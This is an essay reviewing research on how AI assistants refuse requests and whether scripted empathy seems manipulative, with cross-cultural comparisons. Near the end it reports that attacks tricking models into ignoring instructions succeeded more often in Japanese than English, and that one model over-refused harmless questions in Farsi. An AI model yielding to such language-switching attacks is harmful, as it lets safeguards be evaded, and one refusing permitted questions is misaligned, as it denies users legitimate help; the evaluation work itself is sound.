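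In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Users distinguished "hard" refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from "soft" ones that steer the conversation elsewhere. They often found the hard ones shaming, but one woman who used chatbots heavily had come to prefer them because she at least knew what was happening. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to spot their "boilerplate language", and called it camouflage that "pollutes the voice" meant to support her.

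Her account suggests that an empathy script loses its effect over months of use as well as within one conversation. The reason may be that once she recognised the stock phrases, she began to doubt the sincere-sounding sentences around them.

The people Tang and colleagues interviewed still wanted care, and they wanted the assistant to stay present and avoid blaming them. The same woman liked a line from Replika, a companion app, which said it was still learning how to talk about a topic. The line puts the fault on the system, but it works only if it is true. If the rule were permanent, the line would amount to a promise that the answer will change, and the robot research suggests that breaking that promise would do harm. A professional proposed asking a user in crisis which of two helplines they would be more likely to use. Like the airline customers with three solutions, that person would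 get a choice instead of a dismissal.

Some users came to view refusals more favourably over time, as in the firefighting game. Survey participants rated the long-term effects of refusals a little higher than the immediate ones (4.1 compared with 3.5, where 7 is extremely helpful). One man had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital, while others were told to seek care they couldn't reach or didn't trust.

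Therapists said they could work to repair a relationship after refusing a client something, but doubted that a chatbot could. Tang and colleagues note that current designs offer little guidance on what an assistant should do when a user insists. A California law, SB 243, also limits developers' choices by requiring operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. An assistant may therefore have to repeat a referral, but it can first respond to what the person has just said.

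### One certificate, three requests

The evidence suggests a way to handle the certificate over three rounds, though no experiment has tested the whole sequence. The user first asks for the certificate to get Friday off. A good first reply might be: "Sorry, I won't write a certificate for an illness you don't have, because that would be forgery. I can write to your manager and ask for Friday off." This reply apologizes once, briefly, states the decision and the real reason clearly, and offers an alternative, without claiming to understand her stress.

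She then writes that her manager always turns down late requests and that she is exhausted. The scripted response would be to apologise again, more warmly, and repeat the offer. A better one would use the new information: "I still won't write the certificate, for the same reason. If you're too exhausted to work, that may count as sick leave, and some employers accept your own note for a day or two. If not, here's a message that asks to swap shifts or take the day unpaid." The message would follow immediately, which also avoids the problem of the ritual refusal, since she doesn't have to accept an offer before she gets help.

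Finally she asks the assistant to do it just this once, because nobody will check. This gives the assistant no new information it could use to help her, so the reply can be short: "No, I won't write it. The message is ready to send, and I can make it shorter or more formal." More sympathy would distract from the message, and a lecture about honesty would punish her for asking again, when asking again may be normal where she comes from.

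| Part of the reply | First request | Second request | Third request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Once, briefly | Drop | Drop |
| Sympathy | Only for something she has said | Respond to the exhaustion | Only if she adds something |
| Decision | State it plainly | Keep | Keep |
| Reason | Give the real one | Keep the same one | Repeat only if she asks |
| Help | Offer a message | Add options and write the message | Keep it available |

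These replies would suit a hurried airline passenger better than a Peruvian friend. For a user who expects more warmth with each refusal, the last reply could begin "Let's get you that Friday another way", which is friendly without apologising or weakening the decision. If she had written that she couldn't face another day at all, that would matter more than the certificate, and the assistant should ask what she means before saying anything more about her manager.

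## When does scripted empathy seem manipulative?

Scripted sympathy comes closest to manipulation when an assistant offers it instead of an answer. Users also complain that it is insincere or assumes feelings they don't have, but neither fault is necessarily manipulative. In experiments, people value the same comforting words less when they believe a machine wrote them. This seems to be mostly because they doubt that a machine can care, rather than because they suspect a trick.

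### Four complaints and a definition

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. A workable definition is influence that is meant to change what someone thinks or does, and that works by misleading them or playing on their emotions instead of giving them relevant reasons. An assistant may have no purposes of its own, but the company behind it does. For example, a shop might tell its assistant to soothe customers so that they forget about a refund. The case is less clear if nobody planned the effect and training favoured phrases after which people stopped complaining.

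The user who wanted a fake medical certificate might object to "I understand how stressful this must be" in four ways.

| Complaint | What she might say | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | "It doesn't care about me." | Not by itself |
| Pressure | "It's soothing me so I'll stop asking." | Yes, if the soothing replaces an answer |
| Presumption | "I never said I was stressed." | Usually just a mistake |
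| Concealment | "That isn't why it refused." | Yes, if the cover story is meant to steer her |

An insincere phrase doesn't mislead people who already know it is a formality. It becomes manipulative if a company uses the appearance of care to win people's trust and then exploits that trust, for instance by getting them to reveal more about themselves.

Assuming how someone feels can be insulting, as when ChatGPT told people they weren't broken, but a wrong guess about someone's mood is normally a mistake. It becomes pressure if the assistant uses the guess to dismiss an objection. Suppose a user calmly points out that the assistant has given two different reasons for refusing, and it answers, "I can hear how upset you are." This reply makes her argument look like an emotional reaction and doesn't address it.

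Withholding a reason isn't concealment if the assistant does it openly, for example by saying "I won't write this, and I can't go into the reasons." But if it blames a technical fault for a policy decision, it is lying, and the user may waste time trying to work around a fault that doesn't exist.

Some users have described empathy that involved both pressure and concealment. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. A few of them (fewer than a quarter) thought that empathy after a failed task was misplaced and aimed at managing their reactions. One man said it felt manipulative when a chatbot responded to his irritation but skipped over the problem, whether an error or "a refusal to respond". A woman said of a similar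 experience, "I felt they tried to manipulate me a little," and added that it made her less open.

These two people may or may not have been right by the definition above. They could see that the chatbot had talked about their feelings without addressing the problem, but not whether anyone had intended this. A model that has learned to answer annoyance with sympathy would produce the same reply. The distinction may matter little to the developer, since users trust the chatbot less either way.

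### When people notice the tactic

The standard explanation for this kind of suspicion in consumer research is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. It starts from the observation that people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. When they recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, a customer who hears "That jacket really suits you" from a shop assistant on commission may take it as a sales technique rather than the compliment it would be from a friend. The customer will then give it less weight and start wondering what else the assistant would say to make a sale.

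People who recognise a tactic don't always resent it, because they also judge whether it is fair. Most customers know that a waiter's friendliness is part of the job and don't mind. The model therefore predicts that users will resent an empathy script when they both recognise the phrase as a technique and think it serves the company at their expense. A refusal makes them more likely to think this, because they have just failed to get what they wanted.

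An experiment with a refused discount fits this prediction. In *The interpersonal effects of emotion intensity in customer service*, Cheshin, Amit and van Kleef (2018) asked 500 Israeli adults to imagine going to a shop for a phone on special offer. The participants then watched a video of the seller saying either that the discount was available or that it had just ended. He showed mild or intense happiness when the news was good, and mild or intense sadness when it was bad.

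In a study by Cheshin and colleagues, people trusted a seller less and were less satisfied if he displayed intense sorrow when a discount had ended. Intense happiness when the discount was available made no reliable difference to trust or satisfaction. Whether the discount was 5% or 50% didn't matter. Cheshin and colleagues argue that strong emotion suits close relationships but makes people suspect an ulterior motive in a brief commercial exchange.

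Viewers may have trusted the "intense" seller less because of something in his performance other than sadness. For the 50% discount, they rated him as no sadder than the mild seller (2.92 and 2.90 out of 7), although they found his display somewhat more intense.

Across the happy and sad videos, intense emotion lowered trust partly because it seemed inauthentic and partly because it seemed inappropriate. In a second experiment, 306 Israelis heard a cinema employee recommend a film in different tones of voice. They rated strong emotion as much less appropriate (by 1.3 standard deviations) but only slightly less authentic (by 0.25), and their trust fell by 0.83. These results suggest that an assistant's intense sympathy about a medical certificate could seem excessive even to users who believed it was sincere.

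The results for written messages, which are closest to a chatbot's, are mixed. Dutch students trusted a video shop employee less when he wrote with intense sadness about a film that only partly met their request. But when the researchers repeated the test with customers of an online film service, intense sadness had no reliable effect on trust or satisfaction. People may care less about the written refusals they actually receive than about those in an experimenter's scenario.

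How much it matters that warmth seems authentic also depends on how well the task is done. Grandey and colleagues (2005) found that employees' genuine-looking smiles increased customers' satisfaction most when the employees also did the job well. Lechner (2020) cites that study on how task performance affects customers' reactions to displayed emotion. A refusal is at a disadvantage because, from the user's point of view, the job hasn't been done. This may help explain why the people Cao and colleagues interviewed objected particularly to sympathy after failures.

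### The same words, labelled as AI

With machines, researchers can test sincerity in a way that is hard with people, by keeping the words the same and changing the stated author. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the real source of a message from its presumed source. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans. But according to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

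These opposing effects roughly cancelled out, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. When every message was labelled correctly, people felt equally heard by the AI and by the humans.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the label on a larger scale, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote all the replies, but participants who believed that a person had written them rated them as more empathetic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. The label mattered across different models, reply lengths and delays. Participants who believed that a person had replied gave lower ratings if they suspected that the person had used AI.

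Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered its score more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes how researchers had an AI write replies that emphasised understanding a feeling, sharing it, or caring about the person. Replies that showed understanding scored almost the same under either label, but replies that claimed to share the feeling or to care scored higher when people thought a human had written them.

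Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 participants. The label made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The difference was again larger for sharing and caring than for understanding, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Zhao didn't find that people reliably rated human replies lower when they suspected AI assistance, but the sample may have been too small to detect this.

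If this pattern carries over to refusals, "I understand how stressful this must be" should lose less of its effect when it comes from a machine than "I feel awful about this" or "I really care about you." But the replies in these studies responded to what each person had written, so the pattern may not hold for scripted ones.

The same two effects appear when the human replies come from doctors instead of ordinary people. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compares ChatGPT's answers on a medical forum with those of physicians. ChatGPT's answers scored higher for empathy (3.25 compared with 2.60), and answers from either source scored higher when readers believed a physician had written them. ChatGPT's answers labeled as a physician's scored highest.

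People may avoid AI sympathy even when they like it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between sympathetic replies from a human or an AI, always truthfully labelled. They chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the first three studies, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The difference was almost one point on a seven-point scale in the first study, but only about 0.2 points in the third, which used hand-picked human replies, some from trained crisis responders.

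Wenger and colleagues also asked how much effort each reply seemed to have taken. In their first two studies, people thought the AI had put in more effort, and in the second, replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic. A stock phrase shows the least effort, so using one may remove the main advantage AI had in these experiments.

These results don't show that sympathy makes a refusal worse. A person using ChatGPT already knows it is a machine, so any penalty for the AI label applies to all of its sympathy, scripted or not. The replies in the experiments were also meant to comfort people about problems the AI hadn't caused, not to get them to drop a request. The results are relevant to the complaint that scripted empathy is insincere, but they provide very little evidence about whether it is manipulative.

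### Comfort that users know is simulated

The users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 described a similar division. They named five parts of empathy: understanding, resonating (feeling what the other person feels), caring, expressing and helping. Almost all regarded AI empathy as a simulation, and most said it lacked resonating and caring. They still valued the chatbots' understanding, kind wording and practical advice.

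One man said that you "get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it is more comforting that way. Another found it easier to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT because it had no real empathy, so he had no reason to feel embarrassed. Both men recognised that the empathy was simulated and still benefited from it, which suggests that noticing a technique doesn't always ruin it.

Users of a different chatbot, designed to help people rethink stressful events, were more divided. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant called "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, and another said the bot was trying too hard. A third found its message kind even though they knew it was automated. All three were reacting to the same chatbot, so part of the difference must come from what they expected of a machine.

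Most participants in Cao and colleagues' study wanted empathy for personal subjects and little or none when they were looking up facts or trying to get work done. Both needs can arise in the same conversation. One man valued a chatbot's sympathy when his father died, but later found it out of place when he needed a quick answer and the chatbot seemed to be drawing on the earlier exchange. An assistant that has learned about someone's grief could easily make the same mistake when refusing an unrelated request.

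Almost all of the interviewees also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and a few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better. A kind tone is no evidence of good security, so a company that knew about this assumption and added warmth to exploit it would be manipulating users, even those who didn't believe the chatbot had feelings.

The study can't show how common these views are. It was small and limited to the United States, and it excluded people who had never found a chatbot empathetic, who are probably the most likely to object to the idea.

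### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Magnus and colleagues, who are philosophers, argue that a chatbot's apology is always empty, however well it fits the occasion. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that his trust was important to it. Those words could express guilt and sympathy if a person said them, but the philosophers say they are just more words when they come from Copilot.

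Their argument has three main steps, the first of which concerns language. An apology is an act, like an umpire calling a player out, and not merely a report of a fact. It also requires the speaker to have an attitude towards their own conduct. A chatbot can produce the word "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, but repeating them doesn't give it first-person attitudes, just as hearing someone say "I am angry" doesn't make the listener angry.

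Next, they consider whether users could pretend that the chatbot is sorry. Pretending is often useful. Someone who says "look above Orion's belt" doesn't believe there is a hunter in the sky, but the fiction helps a friend find the right stars. Similarly, treating a chatbot's statements as if a knowledgeable speaker had made them can help people learn about the world. Pretending that the chatbot is sorry has no comparable use, because it only adds to the fiction about the chatbot.

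Apologies repair relationships because the injured person can hold the person apologising to a promise to act differently. A chatbot can't make that promise, and it tends to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did that might be showing deference but wouldn't be expressing remorse.

Magnus and colleagues call such apologies "bullshit", borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. They admit that the term doesn't fit perfectly, since an apology isn't true or false. They worry that the apologies will mislead users about who is responsible when something goes wrong. They mention the option of chatbots that never say "I", but accept that apologies might be useful if they became more profuse for graver errors and were absent when the chatbot had made no mistake, because users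 could then learn something from them.

Part of this argument rests on claims that chatbots lack such things as beliefs and intentions, which other philosophers dispute. The moral step depends less on that dispute, because Copilot offered no way to hold it to the concern it expressed about the $130, whatever goes on inside it.

### The reply from ritual

One answer to this argument is that politeness formulas are conventions rather than reports of feeling. People write "Dear Sir" to strangers and ask "How are you?" without wanting to know, and nobody accuses them of lying because everyone knows the convention. On this view, "Sorry, I can't help with that" marks the refusal as polite, which a machine can do as well as a person.

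Magnus and colleagues partly agree. They accept that rote apologies may have some value as "rituals of politeness", and quote the philosopher J. L. Austin, who described saying "I apologize" as going through a ritual. But they think such apologies count for little and can be insulting after serious harm. They also warn that what people believe on reflection may differ from how they react during a conversation. Under a long-standing theory in computing research, known as "computers are social actors", people respond socially to machines that seem human.

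The reply that expressions of care are mere ritual works well for a short "sorry" in a justified refusal, where there is no wrong to repair. It works less well for "I understand how stressful this must be for you", which makes a claim about a particular person, who can reasonably ask whether it is true. The label experiments support this distinction, since people who took all expressions of care as ritual would have no reason to rate a caring message lower because it came from a machine.

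Developers therefore face a choice between a brief stock phrase, which is unlikely to mislead anyone but may sound empty, and a long, tailored expression of sorrow, which sounds better and so can more easily suggest feelings and commitments that may not exist. One way to avoid both problems is a reply that fits the user's situation without describing the assistant's emotions, such as the one about four nights up with a sick child. The user can check that this reply reflects what she wrote.

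A ritual also prevents misunderstanding only if both people know it. The guest who went home hungry had followed the ritual correctly, but his host didn't know it and took his polite "no" literally. Similarly, an apology that one user reads as a formality could seem to another like an oddly personal remark from a piece of software.

### Does suspicion vary by culture?

People in East Asia seem more open than Westerners to socialising with chatbots. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) tested this in two studies with 1,659 people in total. According to the abstract in New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025), compared with university students of European background, those of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative to talking to a human. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* adds that East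 Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot conversation more than those born there, which suggests that upbringing matters. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive than American adults.

The researchers attribute the difference to East Asians' greater tendency to see human qualities in technology. Someone who sees a chatbot as a little like a person might find its sympathy less absurd. But the first study asked about imaginary conversations, and people who are willing to chat with a machine may still not trust it when it refuses a request.

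*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* found a similar contrast in about a million social media posts. Chinese users tended to treat conversational agents as a source of enjoyment and wrote about them positively, while American users saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings. In both countries, people felt better about agents they perceived as warm.

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. People in Japan and South Korea, like those in Germany and the United States, found GPT-4o less humanlike than people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil did, so the responses didn't follow an East-West divide.

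They then varied the chatbot's manner for 2,400 people in six countries. One change made it warmer and more empathetic and had it ask friendly questions. The other gave it a name, a human emoji, casual language and less regular response times. Afterwards, participants could entrust points to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The version with both changes earned no more trust than the plainest one, although people wrote more messages to it.

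The results differed between countries. The more humanlike designs increased people's stated trust and their wish to use AI again in Brazil, but one version reduced both in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may have found it "performative or manipulative", perhaps because familiarity with humanlike machines has made them quick to notice insincerity.

That explanation is a guess, since the researchers didn't ask participants about manipulation. More importantly, the version that put Japanese users off had the name, emoji and casual language but not the added empathy, so the result is a reason to avoid an overfamiliar style, not evidence that Japanese users dislike sympathy. It also comes from about 100 people per version in each country, and the researchers call the national comparisons exploratory.

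Norms of sincerity could matter as much as attitudes to technology. Ide argued that politeness in Japanese mainly means using the form a situation calls for. If so, a formula doesn't need a feeling behind it to be correct. Americans who value frankness, like the women who stressed honesty in Ebsworth and Kodama's interviews, may judge the same formula by whether the speaker means it. On this account, an empty "sorry" should bother American users more than Japanese ones.

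But this contrast is easy to overstate. Gu, who criticised Western politeness theories from a Chinese point of view, treated sincerity as a basic principle of Chinese politeness.

Experience with scripts probably matters too. If people learn to recognise persuasion tactics through exposure, "I understand your frustration" should arouse the most suspicion among those who have heard it most often from companies. A customer in Manila who works in a call centre could therefore be more sceptical than a neighbour who has never phoned one, even though they share cultural norms about sincerity.

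## Can one refusal register serve users everywhere?

A single refusal register probably can't serve users everywhere if that means using the same wording. No study described here presented the same AI refusal to people in several countries, so the closest evidence comes from studies of robots that give bad news or criticism. That evidence suggests that a developer could keep the substance of a refusal the same for everyone but should word it separately for each language. Some of the gentler wordings may leave people unsure whether the answer is no.

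### A robot runs out of chocolate

The IT desk at a Danish university would tell people "we can't help you". Kerstin Fischer, who grew up in Germany, expected "I'm sorry, but…". Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020) followed this up in *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots* by asking Danish and German speakers what they would say to someone whose train was late, whose favourite chocolate was out of stock or who had missed the last bus. The Germans were more likely than the Danes to add "unfortunately" or "I'm sorry" rather than just state the facts.

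The researchers then tested how people perceive such news. Participants chose one of four chocolates for an imaginary year's supply, then watched a video in which a small robot said their choice was unavailable. In the plain version, the robot mentioned a technical problem and told them to choose again. In the sympathetic English version, it added "Oh, I'm really sorry", "unfortunately", "I'm afraid" and a final "sorry!". The 372 people who finished included 196 native speakers of German, 55 of English and 40 of Danish. The other 81 had different native languages and took the study in English.

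Across the groups, people rated the sympathetic robot as friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaged. Sympathy had no overall effect on how professional or formal the robot seemed.

Danes left sympathy out of their own answers more often than the others did, but they seemed to mark the robot down the most for leaving it out, especially on friendliness and politeness. If that is right, the way people refuse is a poor guide to how they like to be refused, and a developer who copied the matter-of-fact Danish style into a Danish chatbot would be making a mistake. But Fischer and Depka Prondzinska don't report a test of whether sympathy mattered more to Danes than to the others, and 40 people split between two videos is a small sample.

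They also conclude that sympathy sounds formal to Danes, but their results don't support this. Danes differed from the other groups on formality whether or not the robot was sympathetic. The scripts may explain this, since the Danish robot used the familiar *du* and the German one used the formal *Sie*.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an empathy script across languages, because the news was the same with and without the script. But participants didn't lose any real chocolate, and the robot was unable rather than unwilling to help. The script also had four softening phrases in two sentences, so the experiment can't show what a single "sorry" would do.

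### Criticism in three national styles

The same researchers' second experiment is closer to pushback. They first asked six people in each of Denmark, Germany and Poland what they thought of a shop selling clothes for cats. The Germans criticised the idea openly and kept to the facts. The Danes and Poles hinted more, presented their criticism as personal opinion and spent more time being friendly.

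The researchers turned each style into English feedback, which a robot used to tell 236 Danes, Germans and Poles that they had done badly at a difficult matching task. All three nationalities, including the Germans, responded worst to the German style, and Danes disliked it most. All three gave the Polish style similar, favourable ratings. Here, one gentle way of criticising people worked better than giving each nationality its own style. However, only 19 to 31 people from each country saw each version, and the styles differed in several ways at once, including humour.

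*When in Rome* (2010), however, found an advantage in matching a user's culture. Chinese and American participants were more likely to follow a robot's recommendations when its communication style, either implicit or explicit, was closer to their own culture's norm. This finding is more relevant to pushback, where the assistant tries to change someone's mind, than to refusal, which takes effect whether or not the user is persuaded.

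A chatbot's manner can also work in one culture but not another. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) compared a chatbot that discussed issues as a partner with a more opinionated one. Americans were less likely to label the partner "disrespectful", and talking to it was indirectly linked to more empathy for people from the other culture. Latin American participants showed no such benefit. The study suggests this may be because the chatbot suited their culture less well.

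People in supposedly indirect cultures do not necessarily want an assistant that always agrees. For *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), people in Japan and the United States wrote imaginary conversations with a voice assistant, and in both countries some of the imagined assistants contradicted their users.

### How models refuse outside English

Models already refuse somewhat differently in different languages. The best evidence comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The paper's summary reports that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejection, which people in those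 cultures would consider impolite.

The Farsi results support this best. English refusals began with "I cannot do…", while Farsi ones began with an explanation and often never stated the refusal. Vij and colleagues suggest that the models learned Iranian manners from their training text. GPT-4o likewise handled *taarof* much better when prompted in Persian. But only one person assessed the Farsi replies, and a model could seem tactful because it misunderstood the request. For example, when asked about creating malware, one model called it unethical in English but gave only general information about software development in Farsi.

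The French evidence is weaker. One French refusal in the report begins *Je ne peux pas te donner de conseils juridiques* ("I can't give you legal advice"), which is as direct as most English ones. It also switches from the familiar *te* to the formal *vous* a few lines later, a mistake that isn't possible in English, which uses *you* for both.

Some replies weren't in the user's language. In one set of tests with Japanese prompts, 62% of the outputs were in English. One model answered half of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

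The problem persists. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it admitted that ChatGPT's style in languages such as Japanese and Korean "can sound stilted or overly literal". It gave no examples and didn't mention refusals, but refusals rely heavily on set phrases, which tend to sound unnatural when translated literally.

Measuring politeness in these languages is also difficult. *LoCar* (2026), which evaluated in-car assistants, found that AI judges confused two neighbouring levels of Korean politeness, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Korean marks the level in the verb ending, so the researchers added a simple program to check endings. Agreement with human judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94.

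A test can also build in a stereotype. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise in which the model completes a refusal in Japanese. The wrong answers include direct refusals that are grammatical but, according to the researchers, socially inappropriate. They wrote the questions from standard references on Japanese usage. Real people are less consistent, and one of Yasui's Japanese respondents put a plain "I can't" between two apologies. Training a model to score well on this exercise might teach it never to say no clearly.

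### Is the boundary in the same place?

A gentler refusal in one language is fair only if the assistant would also refuse the same request in the others. Vij and colleagues had people judge whether each reply was safe and relevant, and scores in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. English replies weren't always the safest, and they scored worse than those in other languages on privacy.

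The gaps were larger when prompts tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. These attacks succeeded against one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Someone trying to get round a refusal could therefore have succeeded more often by switching from English to Japanese. Differences between languages can also hurt honest users. One model was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English, and often refused harmless questions.

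It isn't always obvious which group is worse off. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate, which a model should normally accept. Refusal rates were consistently low in Chinese, which the paper interprets as a sign that models are less sensitive to toxic Chinese text. That may be true, but it also meant that Chinese speakers who wanted text cleaned up were better served.

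The same boundary can also lead to different answers in different countries. The exercise treated some requests to use T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyright violations. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. An assistant can reasonably take account of the law where the user lives, but it can't reliably infer the country from the user's language.

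### Four designs and three users

Suppose three people ask for the false medical certificate. One is a German speaker writing in German, another is a Japanese speaker writing in English, and the third is bilingual and switches from Japanese to English halfway through. The table shows how four possible designs would treat them.

| Design | German speaker, in German | Japanese speaker, in English | Bilingual who switches |
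|---|---|---|---|
| One plain register for all | Clear, if the German is natural | Clear, but perhaps abrupt | Same manner throughout |
| One register per language | The usual German manner | The usual English manner | Manner changes mid-conversation |
| Adaptation to the person | Matches her *du* or *Sie* | May misread her English | Carries over what it has learned |
| Settings chosen by the user | Whatever she selects | Can request more formal English | One setting must work in two languages |

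A single plain register would be the easiest to check, and it wouldn't treat anyone as a representative of their country. "I won't write that, because it would be forgery" is clear in any language. But no wording is neutral everywhere, since a reply in German or Japanese has to use a particular level of formality, which English can leave open. The chocolate experiment also suggests that people in several countries like an expression of regret, so a single register might work better with a short "sorry".

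If each language had its own register, native speakers could write refusals that follow local conventions instead of translating English ones. They would also have to settle details that models may not learn reliably, such as which honorifics to use. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's Hindi and Bengali articles, which many models learn from, use honorifics inconsistently.

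Language is a poor guide to a user's culture. French is an official language in 27 countries, and British and American readers differ even over how strong "quite" is. Grouping users by country wouldn't help much either. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Among those who had used them this way, country accounted for only 4 to 6% of the variation in trust, perceived benefits and willingness to use them, after adjusting for age, religion and other personal characteristics. Differences between people in the same country were far larger.

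This survey didn't ask about refusals, and one that included Asian or African countries might find bigger national differences. But a single "Arab" register, or one for any other broad region, would also hide differences between countries. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and found differences even between countries with similar cultures.

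An assistant can account for these differences by adapting to the individual. It can copy choices it can see, such as the German user's *du*, and respond to troubles she mentions. But the first message often reveals little. If the Japanese user writes "I am terribly sorry to trouble you", she may like formality, or she may have learned the phrase from a textbook. An assistant that guesses her nationality from her name and becomes more deferential is stereotyping her, and she has no way of knowing it.

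There is also little evidence that adaptation builds trust. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the warmer chatbot also matched its personality to the user's style. Users trusted it no more in the points game, and the results ruled out all but a very small effect. However, the experiment doesn't show what matching alone would do, and none of the conversations involved a refusal.

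Letting users choose the tone, as ChatGPT does with its settings for warmth and enthusiasm, avoids having to guess what they prefer. But settings only help people who find them and know in advance how they like to be refused, and some of the creative writers changed their minds within a single project. Everyone else gets the default, so the developer still has to choose one.

A combination would probably work best. Native speakers could write a default for each language, much as the Danish call-centre agents reworked their script. The assistant could adjust it to what the user has written, and the user's settings could override both.

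### Fixed content, flexible form

Under any of these designs, a developer could give everyone the same three things: a clear boundary, a true reason and whatever help remains. The order, directness, honorifics and sympathy could then vary. For the false certificate, the result might look like this:

| Language | Refusal |
|---|---|
| English | "Sorry, I won't write that certificate, because it would be forgery. I can write a message asking for Friday off." |
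| German | *Tut mir leid, aber das Attest schreibe ich nicht, denn das wäre eine Fälschung. Ich kann Ihnen eine Nachricht schreiben, in der Sie um einen freien Freitag bitten.* |
| Japanese | *Moshiwake gozaimasen ga, gizo ni ataru tame, shindansho no sakusei wa itashikanemasu. Kinyobi no kyuka o onegai suru bunmen deshitara, otsukuri itashimasu.* |

The English and German replies state the decision before the reason. The Japanese reply puts the reason first, apologises more formally and uses humble verb forms. But it also refuses to write the certificate, calls it forgery and offers the message.

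The evidence for including a reason is fairly good. Nahar and colleagues found that people who had received reasons felt less negative about the AI's refusals after the session, even if the refusals had been frequent. This was true of people with an average or strong need for closure, meaning a dislike of leaving questions open, but those with a weak need showed no clear benefit. A weak explanation can also backfire, as it did in the Malaysian restaurant study. The strongest evidence for offering help is still the high ratings that Zheng and colleagues found for partial compliance. Both AI studies recruited only in the United States.

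Developers may need to fix a fourth element: who made the decision. Branch and Covaci imagine someone asking a public-service chatbot about a rejected application. If the chatbot says "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", it seems to side with the user against the institution it speaks for. The sentence could be misleading from the agency's chatbot even though it could be honest from an independent assistant, so sympathy is not always just a matter of form.

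### Can the form change without weakening the "no"?

A refusal is firm if the reader understands that asking again won't change the answer. Very polite wording can be firm when readers know the convention. *Itashikanemasu*, in the Japanese reply above, is a set phrase in business Japanese meaning roughly "I find myself unable to do so". It contains no grammatical negative, but Japanese readers recognise it as a refusal. A literal translation such as "I would find it difficult to do that" sounds negotiable in English. President Nixon similarly misread Sato's answer on textile exports.

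The same person may read equivalent phrases differently in two languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers hard geography questions with the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and asked them to decide whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each language pair had 45 participants, who each saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language.

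The Japanese–English bilinguals were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues argue that hedges are so common in Japanese that people discount them. But the participants also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, so they may have trusted the AI more in that language.

If people discount hedges in refusals too, "that may be difficult" could be firm enough in Japanese but too weak in English. A bilingual user who switches from Japanese to English might then think the assistant was giving way. To avoid this, the assistant should word the decision from scratch in English instead of translating its earlier sentence. This is a guess, because the experiment tested claims of fact, not decisions.

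Softening a reply can also change its content, particularly in pushback. When Vij and colleagues used a prompt about denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea. The Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly, so a reader could easily have missed the disagreement.

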